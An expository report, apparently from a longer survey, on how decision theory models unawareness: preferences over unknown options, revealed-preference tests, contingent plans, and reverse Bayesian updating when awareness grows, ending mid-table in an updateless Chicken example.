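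Under A2, the investor needs a difference she can put into words, but it may be a difference in concepts. The computer buyer can value a quantum computer more because she knows that it falls under a concept that an ordinary computer does not. A3 is neutral towards unawareness. Under A3, if she knows of no specific property that distinguishes the machines, she must value them equally, even though she knows that such a property exists. The reader of the magazine article knows that quantum computers are faster at factoring. If speed at factoring is one of the properties in her language, A3 also allows her to pay more for a quantum computer. Halpern and Piermont note that the three principles are equivalent if an agent is aware of every property and concept.

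An example about a contract shows how a concept can stand in for a property the agent cannot name. A buyer wants a certain computer only if it has property Q, but neither she nor the seller is aware of Q. Both are aware of properties P and R and of the concept "quantum computer", although the buyer is unsure how to define it. She considers three states possible:

| State | Does the computer have P? | Does it have Q? | What makes something a quantum computer? | Is this one a quantum computer? |
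|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Having both P and Q | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Having both P and Q | No |
| 3 | No | No | Having none of P, Q and R | Yes |

The buyer wants the computer only in state 1. She cannot ask for a computer with Q, and asking for a quantum computer would also commit her to buying in state 3. But she can agree to buy if the computer has P and is a quantum computer, which is true only in state 1. This contract gives her what she would have asked for if she had been aware of Q.

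The example satisfies A1 and A2 but not A3. Of the properties the buyer is aware of, the computer has the same ones in states 1 and 2, but it is worth more to her in state 1. Halpern and Piermont prove that two parties who are aware of the same things and satisfy A1 and A2 can always write an acceptable contract that leaves no further gains from trade, provided they consider only finitely many states possible. This contract may have to mention concepts. If the parties also satisfy A3 and each knows what the other is aware of, the contract need not mention concepts, because differences they cannot express as properties have no value for them.

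This is the best case for preferences under a description, because the buyer can act on a preference that depends on a property she cannot conceive. But she can conceive of the computer, since Halpern and Piermont assume that every agent is aware of every object and allow unawareness only of properties and concepts. The investor likewise knows both stocks. Hal is unaware of the phone itself, so he has to pick it out by description, without a name or an example in front of him.

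Different descriptions of z can then lead to opposite preferences. Hal prefers "a phone better than x" to x. He may also prefer x to "a phone I have never heard of", because he distrusts unfamiliar products. Phone z fits both descriptions. If a preference under a description were also a preference for whatever fits it, Hal would prefer both z to x and x to z. His preferences are consistent only if their objects are the descriptions. They can still affect what he does, for example by making him wait before he buys. Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a utility to consequences that an agent cannot imagine, but that utility also belongs to a description, "something I cannot imagine", and does not give z its own place in Hal's ranking.

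### Which preferences does completeness require?

Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options, so its demands depend on which options "any two" covers. The four accounts of Hal's relation to z also leave room for different ways of lacking a preference:

| Account | How Hal can lack a preference between x and z | Is his ranking complete? |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | z is outside his preference relation | It can be complete over x and y, but it does not cover z |
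| Implicit preference | He has a true ranking but does not explicitly know it | His true ranking is always complete, while his explicit one leaves out z |
| Dispositional preference | Fair introductions would lead to different rankings, or to none | Only if he would reach one stable ranking of every pair |
| Preference under a description | He ranks descriptions that fit z but not z itself | It can be complete over the descriptions he can formulate |

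On the no-attitude view, completeness does not require Hal to rank z until he hears of it, but then requires him to rank it against everything else immediately. Bradley's layers show why this may be too demanding. Hal might move z from the outermost layer to the next one in, where he is aware of it but has not yet formed an attitude. He then lacks a preference in a different sense, since he could form one by thinking about z. If he thinks about it and still cannot weigh z against x, he finds them incomparable.

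Piermont's true rankings are numerical, so any two options can be compared. Hal can explicitly know that his ranking is complete, since the statement "of any two phones, one is at least as good as the other" does not mention z. He may know this without knowing where a particular phone ranks. If his explicit preferences are incomplete, it is therefore because he does not know his own ranking or is unaware of something in it, not because his values conflict.

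If preferences are dispositions, a modeller cannot guarantee completeness by choosing a set of options or a utility function. Whether Hal's ranking is complete depends on how he would react to each option under every fair introduction, and he probably has no stable ranking of some pairs of phones with mixed advantages. If preferences are held under descriptions, completeness requires Hal to rank x against "a phone I have never heard of", "a phone with a feature I cannot conceive" and every similar description he can form. He could do all of this without ranking x against z.

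## Can unawareness be read from an agent's choices?

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. But Schipper (2012) points out in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* that an experiment may remove the unawareness it was meant to measure, just as the one-dollar test would make Hal aware of phone z. Piermont adds that even asking Hal whether there are phones he doesn't know about might change what he has in mind.

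Mentioning an event to someone can help show whether she had been unaware of it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, note that an uninformative statement, such as "there might or might not be a lawsuit", can change the decision of someone who had not thought of a lawsuit. It should make no difference to someone who had considered a lawsuit and given it a probability of zero. An experimenter could therefore record a choice, make the statement and offer the same choice again. A different answer would suggest that the person had been unaware of the possibility of a lawsuit, unless she took the statement as a hint about how likely one was. But the experimenter would have to know which event to mention, and the person would no longer be unaware of it afterwards.

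### Two bets on the same event

Schipper uses Savage's notion of a null event to identify unawareness from how an agent ranks acts. An event is *null* for an agent if the outcomes that acts give when it happens make no difference to her ranking. Let f_E g be the act that gives the outcome of f if E happens and the outcome of g otherwise. E is null if she is indifferent between f_E g and h_E g for all acts f, g and h. Schipper proves that an agent who maximises expected utility within her own vocabulary is unaware of E exactly when E and its negation are both null.

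Suppose E is "phone z will go on sale". One ticket pays 100 dollars if E is true, and another pays 100 dollars if E is false. For people who care only about the expected amount of money, the tickets have these values:

| Attitude to E | Value of the ticket on E | Value of the ticket on not-E |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that E is true | $100 | $0 |
| Gives E a probability of 0.3 | $30 | $70 |
| Certain that E is false | $0 | $100 |
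| Unaware of E | $0 | $0 |

Anyone who is aware of E values the two tickets at 100 dollars in total, since one of them is sure to pay. Someone who is certain that z will not go on sale values the second ticket at the full 100 dollars. Hal places no value on either ticket.

In an ordinary state space, an agent for whom E and not-E are both null must be indifferent between all acts, because changing an act's payoffs first in E and then in not-E can turn it into any other act, and neither change matters to her. Schipper avoids this result by using the lattice of Heifetz and colleagues, where some states are described in a vocabulary that cannot express E. Hal considers only those states possible, so only the payoffs in them affect his choices.

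Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, defines knowledge in the same way. An agent knows E if not-E is null and E is non-null, and she is aware of E if E or not-E is non-null. These definitions give the same results as the lattice model's own.

One could still describe Hal's choices with ordinary probabilities by assigning probability zero to every state whose description includes z. E and not-E would then both have probability zero, and the probabilities of the states in Hal's own vocabulary would sum to 1. Schipper calls these probabilities "impersonal" because Hal could not use them in his reasoning without being aware of E.

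### How much of an act does the agent take in?

Schipper illustrates the criterion with a buyer who can acquire a firm under one of three contracts. They differ only in who bears the cost of a possible lawsuit, and in whether the buyer owes the seller extra compensation if there is no lawsuit:

| Contract | Buyer's payoff if there is a lawsuit | Buyer's payoff if there is none | Payoff she sees if she never thinks of a lawsuit |
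|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers contract 2 to contract 3. A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three.

This result depends on the last column. An act in Schipper's model is a label, such as "buy the firm", with a payoff for every state in every vocabulary. The agent sees only the payoffs in her own vocabulary, and the model assumes that facing an act never makes her aware of anything new. The lawsuit clause must therefore be in fine print that she does not take in. Likewise, Hal would have to be offered the two tickets without learning what they are bets on.

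The column also assumes that all three contracts look the same to an unaware buyer. Dekel and colleagues discuss a different proposal, by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon, in which an unaware agent takes for granted that the unforeseen event will not happen. In their example, an investment in Haiti returns 10 in normal times and loses 100 if there is a revolution. An investor who has never thought of a revolution expects a return of 10, and so does one who has ruled a revolution out. Dekel and colleagues point out that in some settings these two investors make the same choices.

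If the buyer of the firm thinks like this investor, she sees contract 3 as a payoff of 80 and prefers contract 2. Schipper's criterion would then wrongly classify her as someone who has considered the lawsuit and ruled it out. The criterion can distinguish unawareness from certainty only if the unaware agent has no such default.

Schipper accepts that reading the fine print sometimes makes people aware of new events. Suppose a buyer chooses f over g. She is then offered g or h, and reading h makes her aware of something. She now chooses g over h, and h over f. Her three choices form a cycle, but it should happen only once, because she now prefers g to f and should choose g if offered the two again. An observer could tell from this that her awareness had changed, but not what she had become aware of.

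A full test would also need her choices when she is aware of E but not F, and when she is aware of F but not E. After the first set of choices, the experimenter would have to make her unaware of E again, and Schipper doubts that any experiment could do this systematically. Schipper finds it more natural to treat the model as someone else's beliefs about what the agent would choose.

Piermont raises a further problem for treating acts as labels. If the modeller does not know what the labels stand for, he sees the agent's choices only through his own limited view of the world. If he does know, he can discover nothing about an agent who is aware of more than he is.

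### Refusing every plan

Piermont's own method never presents the agent with anything new. In the smartphone story, Hal's mother, Avril, will buy the phone for him in six months, and he has to give her instructions today. If he is unsure only about prices, he can tell her to buy x if it costs less than y, and otherwise y. This is a *contingent plan*, which names one option for each thing he might know by then. If he suspects there are phones he has never heard of, he can't write a plan he is sure will get him the best one. "Buy whichever phone I would like most" is not a contingent plan, because it leaves Avril to work out which phone that is.

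A plan is *acceptable* to Hal if he knows today that it will name an available phone and that, when he buys, he will not know of any phone he prefers to the one it names. The plan only has to do as well as waiting until then to choose, so it can leave out durability if he won't find out how durable the phones are before he buys.

Piermont proves that an agent who is aware of everything always has an acceptable plan if there are finitely many states and each has a best option. He can list everything he might learn and what he would choose in each case, so uncertainty alone gives him no reason to pay to delay his choice.

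In another of Piermont's examples, no plan is acceptable. There are two states, and in both x is worth 0 and y is worth 1. Phone z is worth 2 but exists only in the second state. Hal is in the first state and is aware of x and y, but he can't tell the states apart until later. An acceptable plan would have to name z for the second state, and he can't name it, so he rejects every plan. Yet he isn't missing any option, because z doesn't exist in the actual state.

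The converse theorem therefore shows only that an agent who finds every plan unacceptable knows that he *may* be unaware of something. His refusal reveals a suspicion, which could be wrong.

### Naming a price for commitment

To measure this suspicion, Piermont proposes asking Hal to state a plan and the smallest payment he would accept to commit to it. Suppose he says 20 dollars. The experimenter then draws an amount at random. If it is at least 20 dollars, Hal receives it and must follow the plan; otherwise, he receives nothing and chooses his phone in six months. The procedure adapts a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964.

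Hal does best by stating his true price. If he asked for 30 dollars and the experimenter drew 25, he would miss a deal he would gladly have taken. If he asked for 10 and the experimenter drew 15, he would have to commit for less than waiting is worth to him. He should also name his best plan, because he needs the least money to accept it.

A fully aware agent has an acceptable plan, so he asks for no money to commit to it. If Hal asks for 20 dollars and the experimenter draws 15, Hal turns down 15 dollars to keep his choice open. No amount of uncertainty about the phones he already knows of would explain that choice.

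The experimenter does not mention phones and need not have heard of z. This handles the measurement problem much better than bets hidden in fine print, although being offered money to commit might make a wary person wonder what he is missing.

The procedure cannot detect naive unawareness. If Hal believes that x and y are the only phones, he can write a plan that covers every case he considers possible. He sees no advantage in waiting, so he asks for nothing. He may regret the plan when he hears about z, but his choice today is the same as a fully aware agent's.

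Nor does a positive price reveal a ranking of z, since it reflects what Hal thinks he might gain from whatever he discovers.

People may also refuse a plan for other reasons. The agents in the model work out the consequences of what they know without effort, but a real person may find it tedious to list every contingency. Piermont mentions that a plan may be hard to enforce. Hal's plan depends on what he will know in six months, which a court may be unable to verify, so he might prefer to wait even if he were aware of every phone. An experimenter would have to rule out these explanations before taking a positive price as evidence of suspicion.

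### Why an employer might hide a good option

Suspicion can also affect what other people are willing to tell an agent. In Piermont's next example, Avril wants to hire Hal to write a computer program over the summer, but Hal could develop his own app instead. Hal knows two programming languages, C++ and Java. C++ is best for Avril's program in state 1. In state 2, Java is better than C++, but Haskell would be better still. Avril knows about Haskell, but Hal does not.

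Avril could offer a contract that uses Haskell in state 2. But hearing of Haskell would show Hal how little he knows about programming, and he would start to think that he could achieve much more on his own. Piermont gives numbers for a case with this structure. Each pair shows the payoffs in state 1 and state 2, which Avril considers equally likely:

| Contract | Hal's payoffs | What Hal thinks he could get on his own | Avril's payoffs | Does Hal accept? |
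|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ or Java, with a bonus of 1 for Hal in state 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| C++ or Haskell, with no bonus | 3, 5 | 6, 5 | 4, 4 | No |
| C++ or Haskell, with a bonus of 3 for Hal in state 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 1, 4 | Yes |

The second contract is better than the first for both of them in state 2 and no worse for either in state 1. But Hal would accept it only with a bonus that would reduce Avril's average payoff to 2.5. The Java contract gives her an average of 3, so she offers that and doesn't mention Haskell.

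Haskell's own value explains only part of Hal's reaction. Haskell is worth 5 to him in state 2, which accounts for the rise in his own project's value there from 4 to 5. In state 1, Haskell is worth only 2, less than C++, so the rise from 3 to 6 comes entirely from what else he now thinks he might discover. If he were naively unaware, he would add Haskell to the options he knows, value his project at 3 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, and accept the second contract.

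Piermont turns this into a general result. If a worker accepts a contract that leaves out an option both sides would strictly prefer in the same states, the worker must be aware of his unawareness. Employers may hide options from naive workers too, but only where the two sides disagree about the option's value. An observer would have to know about the hidden option to use the result.

Avril can do better with an incomplete contract, which specifies C++ for state 1 and leaves state 2 for later. If state 2 occurs, she tells Hal about Haskell and offers a contract worth 5 to him, which matches what he then expects from his own project. She gets 4 in both states. However, the gap in the contract might make Hal suspicious before he signs, a possibility Piermont leaves for future work.

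### Flexibility and hedges

In 1979, David Kreps modeled the desire to keep one's options open. In his model, an agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. She has a *preference for flexibility* if she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and sometimes strictly prefers the larger one. Svetlova and van Elst write that the more unaware a decision maker is, the more flexibility she wants.

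But a fully aware agent can want flexibility too. Piermont gives an example with three items that are worth 0, 1 and 2 in one state and 2, 1 and 0 in the other. An agent who will learn the state before the final choice prefers a menu with the first and third items to a menu with only the second, because one of the two will be worth 2. Piermont proves that any ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms could belong to a fully aware agent, so Kreps's test can't distinguish unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Offering the agent contingent plans can distinguish them, because such plans let an uncertain agent use what she will learn without delaying her choice.

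Asen Kochov tries to distinguish unforeseen events from ambiguous ones, whose probabilities are unclear to the agent. *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov 2010) proves that a broad class of models of choice over time, including the recursive models of ambiguity, implies perfect foresight. An agent who fails to foresee some events can therefore behave in ways these models rule out. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov 2018) also uses choices over time to draw the distinction.

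Piermont describes a method, from a 2015 draft of Kochov's paper, for telling from an agent's choices which events she foresees. The agent ranks sequences of acts, some of which hedge each other, meaning their payoffs offset. She foresees an event if bets on it never spoil an otherwise perfect hedge. If she does not foresee the event, she cannot properly forecast what an act will pay when it happens, so a bet on it can spoil the hedge.

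Kochov's unforeseen events are never null, whereas Schipper treats an event as null whenever the agent is unaware of it. They differ because Kochov's agent is aware of her own unawareness. If she suspects that a contract's fine print contains something she has not thought of, the terms in that fine print can affect how she values the contract. Schipper's model rules this out by assuming that events the agent is unaware of never affect her ranking. So even if someone could carry out the test with the two tickets, it might fail to detect people who are unaware of an event but suspect that there is something they have not thought of.

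Piermont objects that the acts in Kochov's draft already contain the events that the agent supposedly cannot conceive. The agent can rank these acts, so her mistakes might show that she misinterprets them rather than that she is unaware of anything. A similar objection applies to Schipper's contracts, since a buyer who overlooks a clause about a lawsuit may still know what a lawsuit is.

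## What should happen to beliefs and preferences when awareness grows?

When Hal hears of phone z, he has to fit it into beliefs and preferences he formed without it. The standard theory of learning doesn't cover this, because it deals only with finding out whether familiar possibilities are true.

That theory is *conditionalisation*. If an agent learns A and nothing more, her new probability for any proposition B should equal her old probability for B given A:

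P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, and both rain and cold weather a probability of 0.4. If she learns that it will rain, her new probability for cold weather is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This calculation divides by her old probability for what she has learned. If she had never thought of mist, she has no old probability for "it will be misty". Setting that probability to zero doesn't help, because the formula would then divide by zero.

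Conditionalising on other evidence also cannot raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø describe this as a universe that can only shrink. The agent rules out possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest, but she never adds new ones.

Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two parts: the agent becomes certain of A, and every probability conditional on A stays the same. The second part, *rigidity*, makes the rule conservative because it preserves the relations among beliefs that the new information does not affect. Most proposals about awareness growth try to preserve something similar.

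### Expansion and refinement

Richard Bradley distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth with an example about the weather, which Mahtani sets out in detail. Someone thinks that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which gives her eight possibilities. Her awareness can then grow in two ways:

| Kind of growth | What occurs to her | Effect on the eight possibilities |
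|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The air may be humid or not | Each splits in two, making sixteen |
| Expansion | It may be misty, which excludes the other four kinds of weather | They stay whole, and cold mist and hot mist join them, making ten |

Bradley sees no reason for the agent to change her mind about the old possibilities in a refinement. If she gave cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, she should still do so, and divide the 0.2 between its humid and dry versions. In an expansion, the old probabilities must fall if mist is to have any probability, and Bradley holds that they should all fall by the same proportion.

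A single rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, covers both kinds of growth. If P is her probability function before her awareness grows and P⁺ is the one afterwards, then for any old possibilities A and B with positive probability:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose she gives cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and then decides that mist deserves 0.2. The old possibilities now share 0.8, so she multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.8:

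| Possibility | Before she thinks of mist | After she thinks of mist | If she then learns that it will not be misty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold rain | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Cold snow | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| The other six | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Mist | None | 0.2 | 0 |

Cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow throughout. The last column shows why the rule has its name, because ordinary conditionalisation on "no mist" restores her original probabilities.

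De Canson does not accept that there are two kinds of growth, and would treat the discovery of mist as a refinement too, by splitting a catch-all such as "some other weather".

### Where the rule comes from

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preference. In their framework, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. If Hal can buy x or y, and either phone would please or disappoint him, there are 2² = 4 states. He can then make three sorts of discovery:

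| Discovery | Example | Effect on Hal's four states |
|---|---|---|
| A new consequence | A phone might catch fire | Five more states join them, making 3² = 9 |
| A new act | He could buy z | Each splits in two, depending on whether z would please him, making 2³ = 8 |
| A new link | He was sure that x would please him, but learns that it might not | The list stays the same, but two states he had ruled out become possible |

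So if z can only please or disappoint Hal, hearing of it is a refinement. The third discovery is the only one that involves no unawareness in this report's sense, because Hal could already conceive of x disappointing him. Karni and Vierø's historical example is a hospital in Panama where French doctors stood the bed legs in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about the bowls and yellow fever, but they did not suspect that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread the disease.

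Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. Two axioms then connect her old preferences with her new ones when she discovers a consequence:

- *Invariant risk preferences*: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two acts have the same outcome as each other in every new state, she ranks them as she did when she knew only the old states.

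The weather example shows why the old probability ratios stay the same. Suppose one bet gives a prize worth 10 units of utility if there is cold rain, another gives a prize worth 40 if there is cold snow, and losing either is worth 0. At first she is indifferent between the bets, since 0.4 × 10 = 0.1 × 40 = 4. Then she thinks of mist, in which both bets lose. Awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent, and invariant risk preferences mean the prizes are still worth 10 and 40 on a common scale. So 10 × P⁺(cold rain) = 40 × P⁺(cold snow), and cold rain must still be four times as likely as cold snow.

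When an agent becomes aware of a new act, a similar axiom called projection consistency requires her to treat the group of states that replaces an old state as she treated the old state.

The first axiom is unnecessary because it follows from the others. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, cite a proof of this by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. If one act gives lottery p in every old state, another gives lottery q in every old state, and the two agree in every new state, awareness consistency already applies to them, so it determines how the agent ranks p and q.

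### What happens to preferences?

These axioms do not require Hal to keep his old ranking of x and y. Suppose x has an expected utility of 10 for him and y has 9. He then learns that phones can catch fire, and assigns probability 0.2 to a new state in which x catches fire and has a utility of −50, while y still has 9. The expected utility of x is now 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so he prefers y. He still prefers x on the assumption that nothing catches fire, and awareness consistency requires him to keep only this conditional preference.

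The axioms also don't determine where z ranks. If z can only please or disappoint him, he already has utilities for both consequences, but he still needs a probability that z will please him. If z offers something he has never conceived of, he needs a utility for that as well. The theory extends his old utilities to the new consequence but doesn't specify what utility it should have.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they deny that this puts it at a disadvantage to ordinary Bayesianism, which does not specify what an agent's first probabilities should be either. In both theories, once the missing probabilities have been inferred from the agent's choices, the updating rule determines the rest.

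Chakravarty and colleagues show how one more assumption can reduce what is missing. Suppose Hal is sure that x will work and gives y a probability of 0.7 of working. He then learns that x has a 0.1 chance of failing. Reverse Bayesianism tells him to multiply the probabilities of his two old states by 0.9. If the two phones also fail independently of each other, he can divide the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions:

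| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both phones work | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Only x works | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Only y works | 0 | 0.07 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0.03 |

He still needs a basis for the figure of 0.1, and independence is often false. For example, the phones might have batteries from the same factory. In Chakravarty and colleagues' own example of HIV, the risks from sharing needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

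They also report a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who show that when someone discovers a new consequence, the theory makes no distinctive prediction about her choices among the acts actually open to her. Bets on rain and snow could reveal whether she kept the old ratio of their probabilities, but someone buying a phone isn't offered such bets. If Hal switches from x to y after hearing about fires, an observer can always attribute the switch to the probability or the utility he gives to a fire.

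### Discoveries that favour one old possibility

The derivation depends on awareness consistency, which is doubtful when the new possibility bears on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. He now considers an affair much less likely relative to a warm friendship, and it is hard to call him irrational for changing the ratio of the two probabilities.

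Their examples also include a refinement. Someone is going to a cinema to see a film that will be in either French or German and will be either a thriller or a comedy. It occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She knows the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although the new distinction only divides possibilities she was already aware of.

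One could object that she had this evidence about the owner all along and failed to use it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she found the flaw in her old beliefs by becoming more aware, and they see no reason for her to preserve ratios she now thinks were mistaken.

Another defence splits the change into two steps, in which her awareness first grows with the old ratios intact and she then learns something that alters them. But nothing happens between the steps for her to learn from. Steele and Stefánsson find the spontaneous learning in the second step hard to justify except as a way to save the rule.

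In earlier work they proposed to restrict the rule to growth that is *evidentially irrelevant* to the comparison between A and B. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the newly conceived possibilities is true. The growth is irrelevant to A versus B if either of these conditions holds:

- A and B both have a probability of zero given N.
- The ratio of A to B given N is the same as their old ratio.

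The surprise party meets neither condition. If the two are planning a party, a warm friendship is still quite likely but an affair is much less likely, and this differs from how he compared them before. The restricted rule therefore lets him change the ratio of their probabilities.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani uses two cases with the same structure to argue that this restriction fails too. In the first, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives each man a 0.5 probability of being the singer. As far as she is aware, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" are equivalent. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

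In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker believes the tails side always shows a lion, so she assigns "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then becomes aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism gives an absurd answer in both cases. "Tenant" and "Bob" were equally probable before, so they must remain so, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions does not help. "Landlord" must remain as probable as "tenant", which fixes both at 0.5. It must also remain as probable as "Bob", so "Bob" gets 0.5 too, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant. The same reasoning leaves nothing for Stonehenge.

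Suppose instead that the new possibility deserves 0.2. The natural answers then differ:

| The singer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | None | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 |

| The coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stonehenge | None | 0.2 |
| Any tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guest should keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and raise the probability of "tenant". The onlooker should keep heads and tails equally probable and lower the probability of "lion", because learning about a second design gives her no reason to think that a fair coin favours tails.

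The restricted rule gets the first case right and the second wrong. In the second case, heads and lion are both impossible if the coin lands with Stonehenge showing, so the growth in awareness counts as irrelevant to heads versus lion, and their probabilities must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and lion get 0.4 each, and the onlooker must believe that a fair coin has a 0.6 probability of landing tails.

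Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction could separate the two cases, since their old probabilities and logical relations match exactly. She thinks the difference lies in the dispositional attitudes that the guest already had towards the other tenant and the onlooker already had towards Stonehenge.

But the two women also have different reasons for their initial probabilities, and they are aware of those reasons from the start. The onlooker knows that the coin is fair, which supports her 0.5 for heads however many designs there are. The guest assigned 0.5 to the landlord only because she could think of two people, so she has no comparable reason to keep that number. This difference does not help to defend reverse Bayesianism, which is based only on the old probabilities and not on the reasons for them. It does suggest that we can explain the different answers without attributing to anyone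 attitudes towards possibilities she has not conceived.

### What is left of the restricted rule?

A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that "the singer is a tenant" becomes a different proposition once the guest has thought of another tenant, so the rule does not apply between its new probability and the old one. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness replaced the old propositions with new ones, there would be no old ratios left to preserve, and the rule would have no content.

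Steele and Stefánsson consider a more promising fallback, *awareness rigidity*. It requires the agent to keep her old probabilities on the assumption that one of the possibilities she already knew of is true. This works well for nineteenth-century physicists, who had never thought of Einstein's special theory of relativity. When they heard of it, they could rightly become more confident that the measured speed of light does not depend on the observer's motion, while keeping the same probabilities on the assumption that Newton was right.

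The coin example is also a counterexample to awareness rigidity. Here "how things were before" is "heads or lion". Awareness rigidity requires the probability of lion, conditional on "heads or lion", to stay at its old value of 0.5, but on the natural answer it is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. The film example is another counterexample, because every old possibility splits and none is added. "How things were before" therefore covers every possibility, and awareness rigidity forbids any change.

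Steele and Stefánsson responded to Mahtani by adding a second condition to their restricted rule. The ratio of A's probability to B's now stays the same if the growth is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison and awareness rigidity holds for A and B. In the tenant case, both conditions hold for the landlord and Bob, who each have probability 0.5 once the guest sets the other tenant aside. In the coin case, the second condition fails for heads and for lion, so the rule no longer requires their probabilities to stay equal.

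This avoids the wrong answer. But, as Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge, the principle now describes when an old ratio will survive and no longer requires anyone to preserve it, because the two conditions logically guarantee the conclusion. The conditions are not necessary either, since heads and tails keep their old ratio in the coin case even though awareness rigidity fails for both.

They conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth. Learning that A is true leaves beliefs conditional on A unchanged. But a new possibility may bear on any old belief, so the agent has to judge which ones it affects. This is often easy. Someone deciding whether to rent a flat may realise that the owner could sell it, which gives her no reason to change her view of whether the new neighbours will be noisy.

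### When a discovery rules out old possibilities

Some discoveries both add and remove possibilities. Chakravarty and colleagues mention that Karni and co-authors later generalised the theory to cover new consequences that rule out states the agent had thought possible. Reverse Bayesianism then applies only among the earlier states that have not been ruled out.

Suppose the discovery of mist also rules out cold snow. The remaining seven old possibilities used to have a total probability of 0.9. If mist takes 0.2, they now share 0.8:

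| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold rain | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.36 |
| Cold snow | 0.1 | 0 |
| The other six | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.44 |
| Mist | None | 0.2 |

Cold rain keeps its ratio of four to five with the other six. The calculation combines ordinary conditionalisation, which removes cold snow, with an expansion, which adds mist.

If a discovery removes most of the old possibilities, few probability ratios are left to keep, and the agent may do better to start again. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of the European Economic Association*) studied experimentally when people do this. Participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their old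 model for a completely different view of the uncertainty they faced.

A 2020 version of the paper describes two preregistered experiments. Participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one, which is consistent with naive unawareness.

Individual participants may have departed from the old ratios even though the group showed no systematic departure, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The results also concern how people revise their beliefs, whereas Mahtani's cases concern how they should. Still, the results are fairly consistent with those cases. People seem to keep the old ratios while their earlier view of the possibilities remains useful, and to drop them when they have reason to think it no longer applies.

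### Plans made before awareness grows

Some philosophers treat conditionalisation as a rule for planning, on which an agent should plan, before the evidence arrives, to conditionalise on whatever she learns. They can defend it with a *Dutch book argument*, which shows that an agent who plans otherwise is vulnerable to a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that such an argument could support a general rule for awareness growth. Hal cannot plan what to believe on hearing of z, because the plan would have to mention z.

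But he can give Avril instructions that leave z out and then hear of z before she buys. He could keep those instructions, or ask what he would have told her if he had known about z.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin examine this choice for *updateless* agents, who follow the plan that was best from their starting point even when new information makes another action look better. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to her original plan even when her awareness grows. An *open-minded* one works out what probabilities she should have started with, given everything she can now conceive of, and switches to the plan that would have been best by those probabilities.

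Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice and an opponent drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Her opponent moves first, but he predicts her plan perfectly and chooses his best response to it. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice plans to swerve whenever her opponent dares, he will dare, and she gets −1. If she plans to dare whatever he does, he will swerve, and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore commits to daring. An agent who reconsidered after seeing him dare would swerve to avoid the crash, and he would dare because he expected this.

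Now suppose there is also a "crazy" type of opponent, who dares no matter what she plans. Alice has never thought of this type. She expects her opponent to swerve, sees him dare, and only then realises that he might be crazy. If the probability she should have given to this at the start is p, always daring has an expected utility of −10p. Swerving when he dares has a utility of −1, so it is the better plan if p is above 0.1. With p = 0.5, the two attitudes compare as follows:

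| Alice's attitude | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
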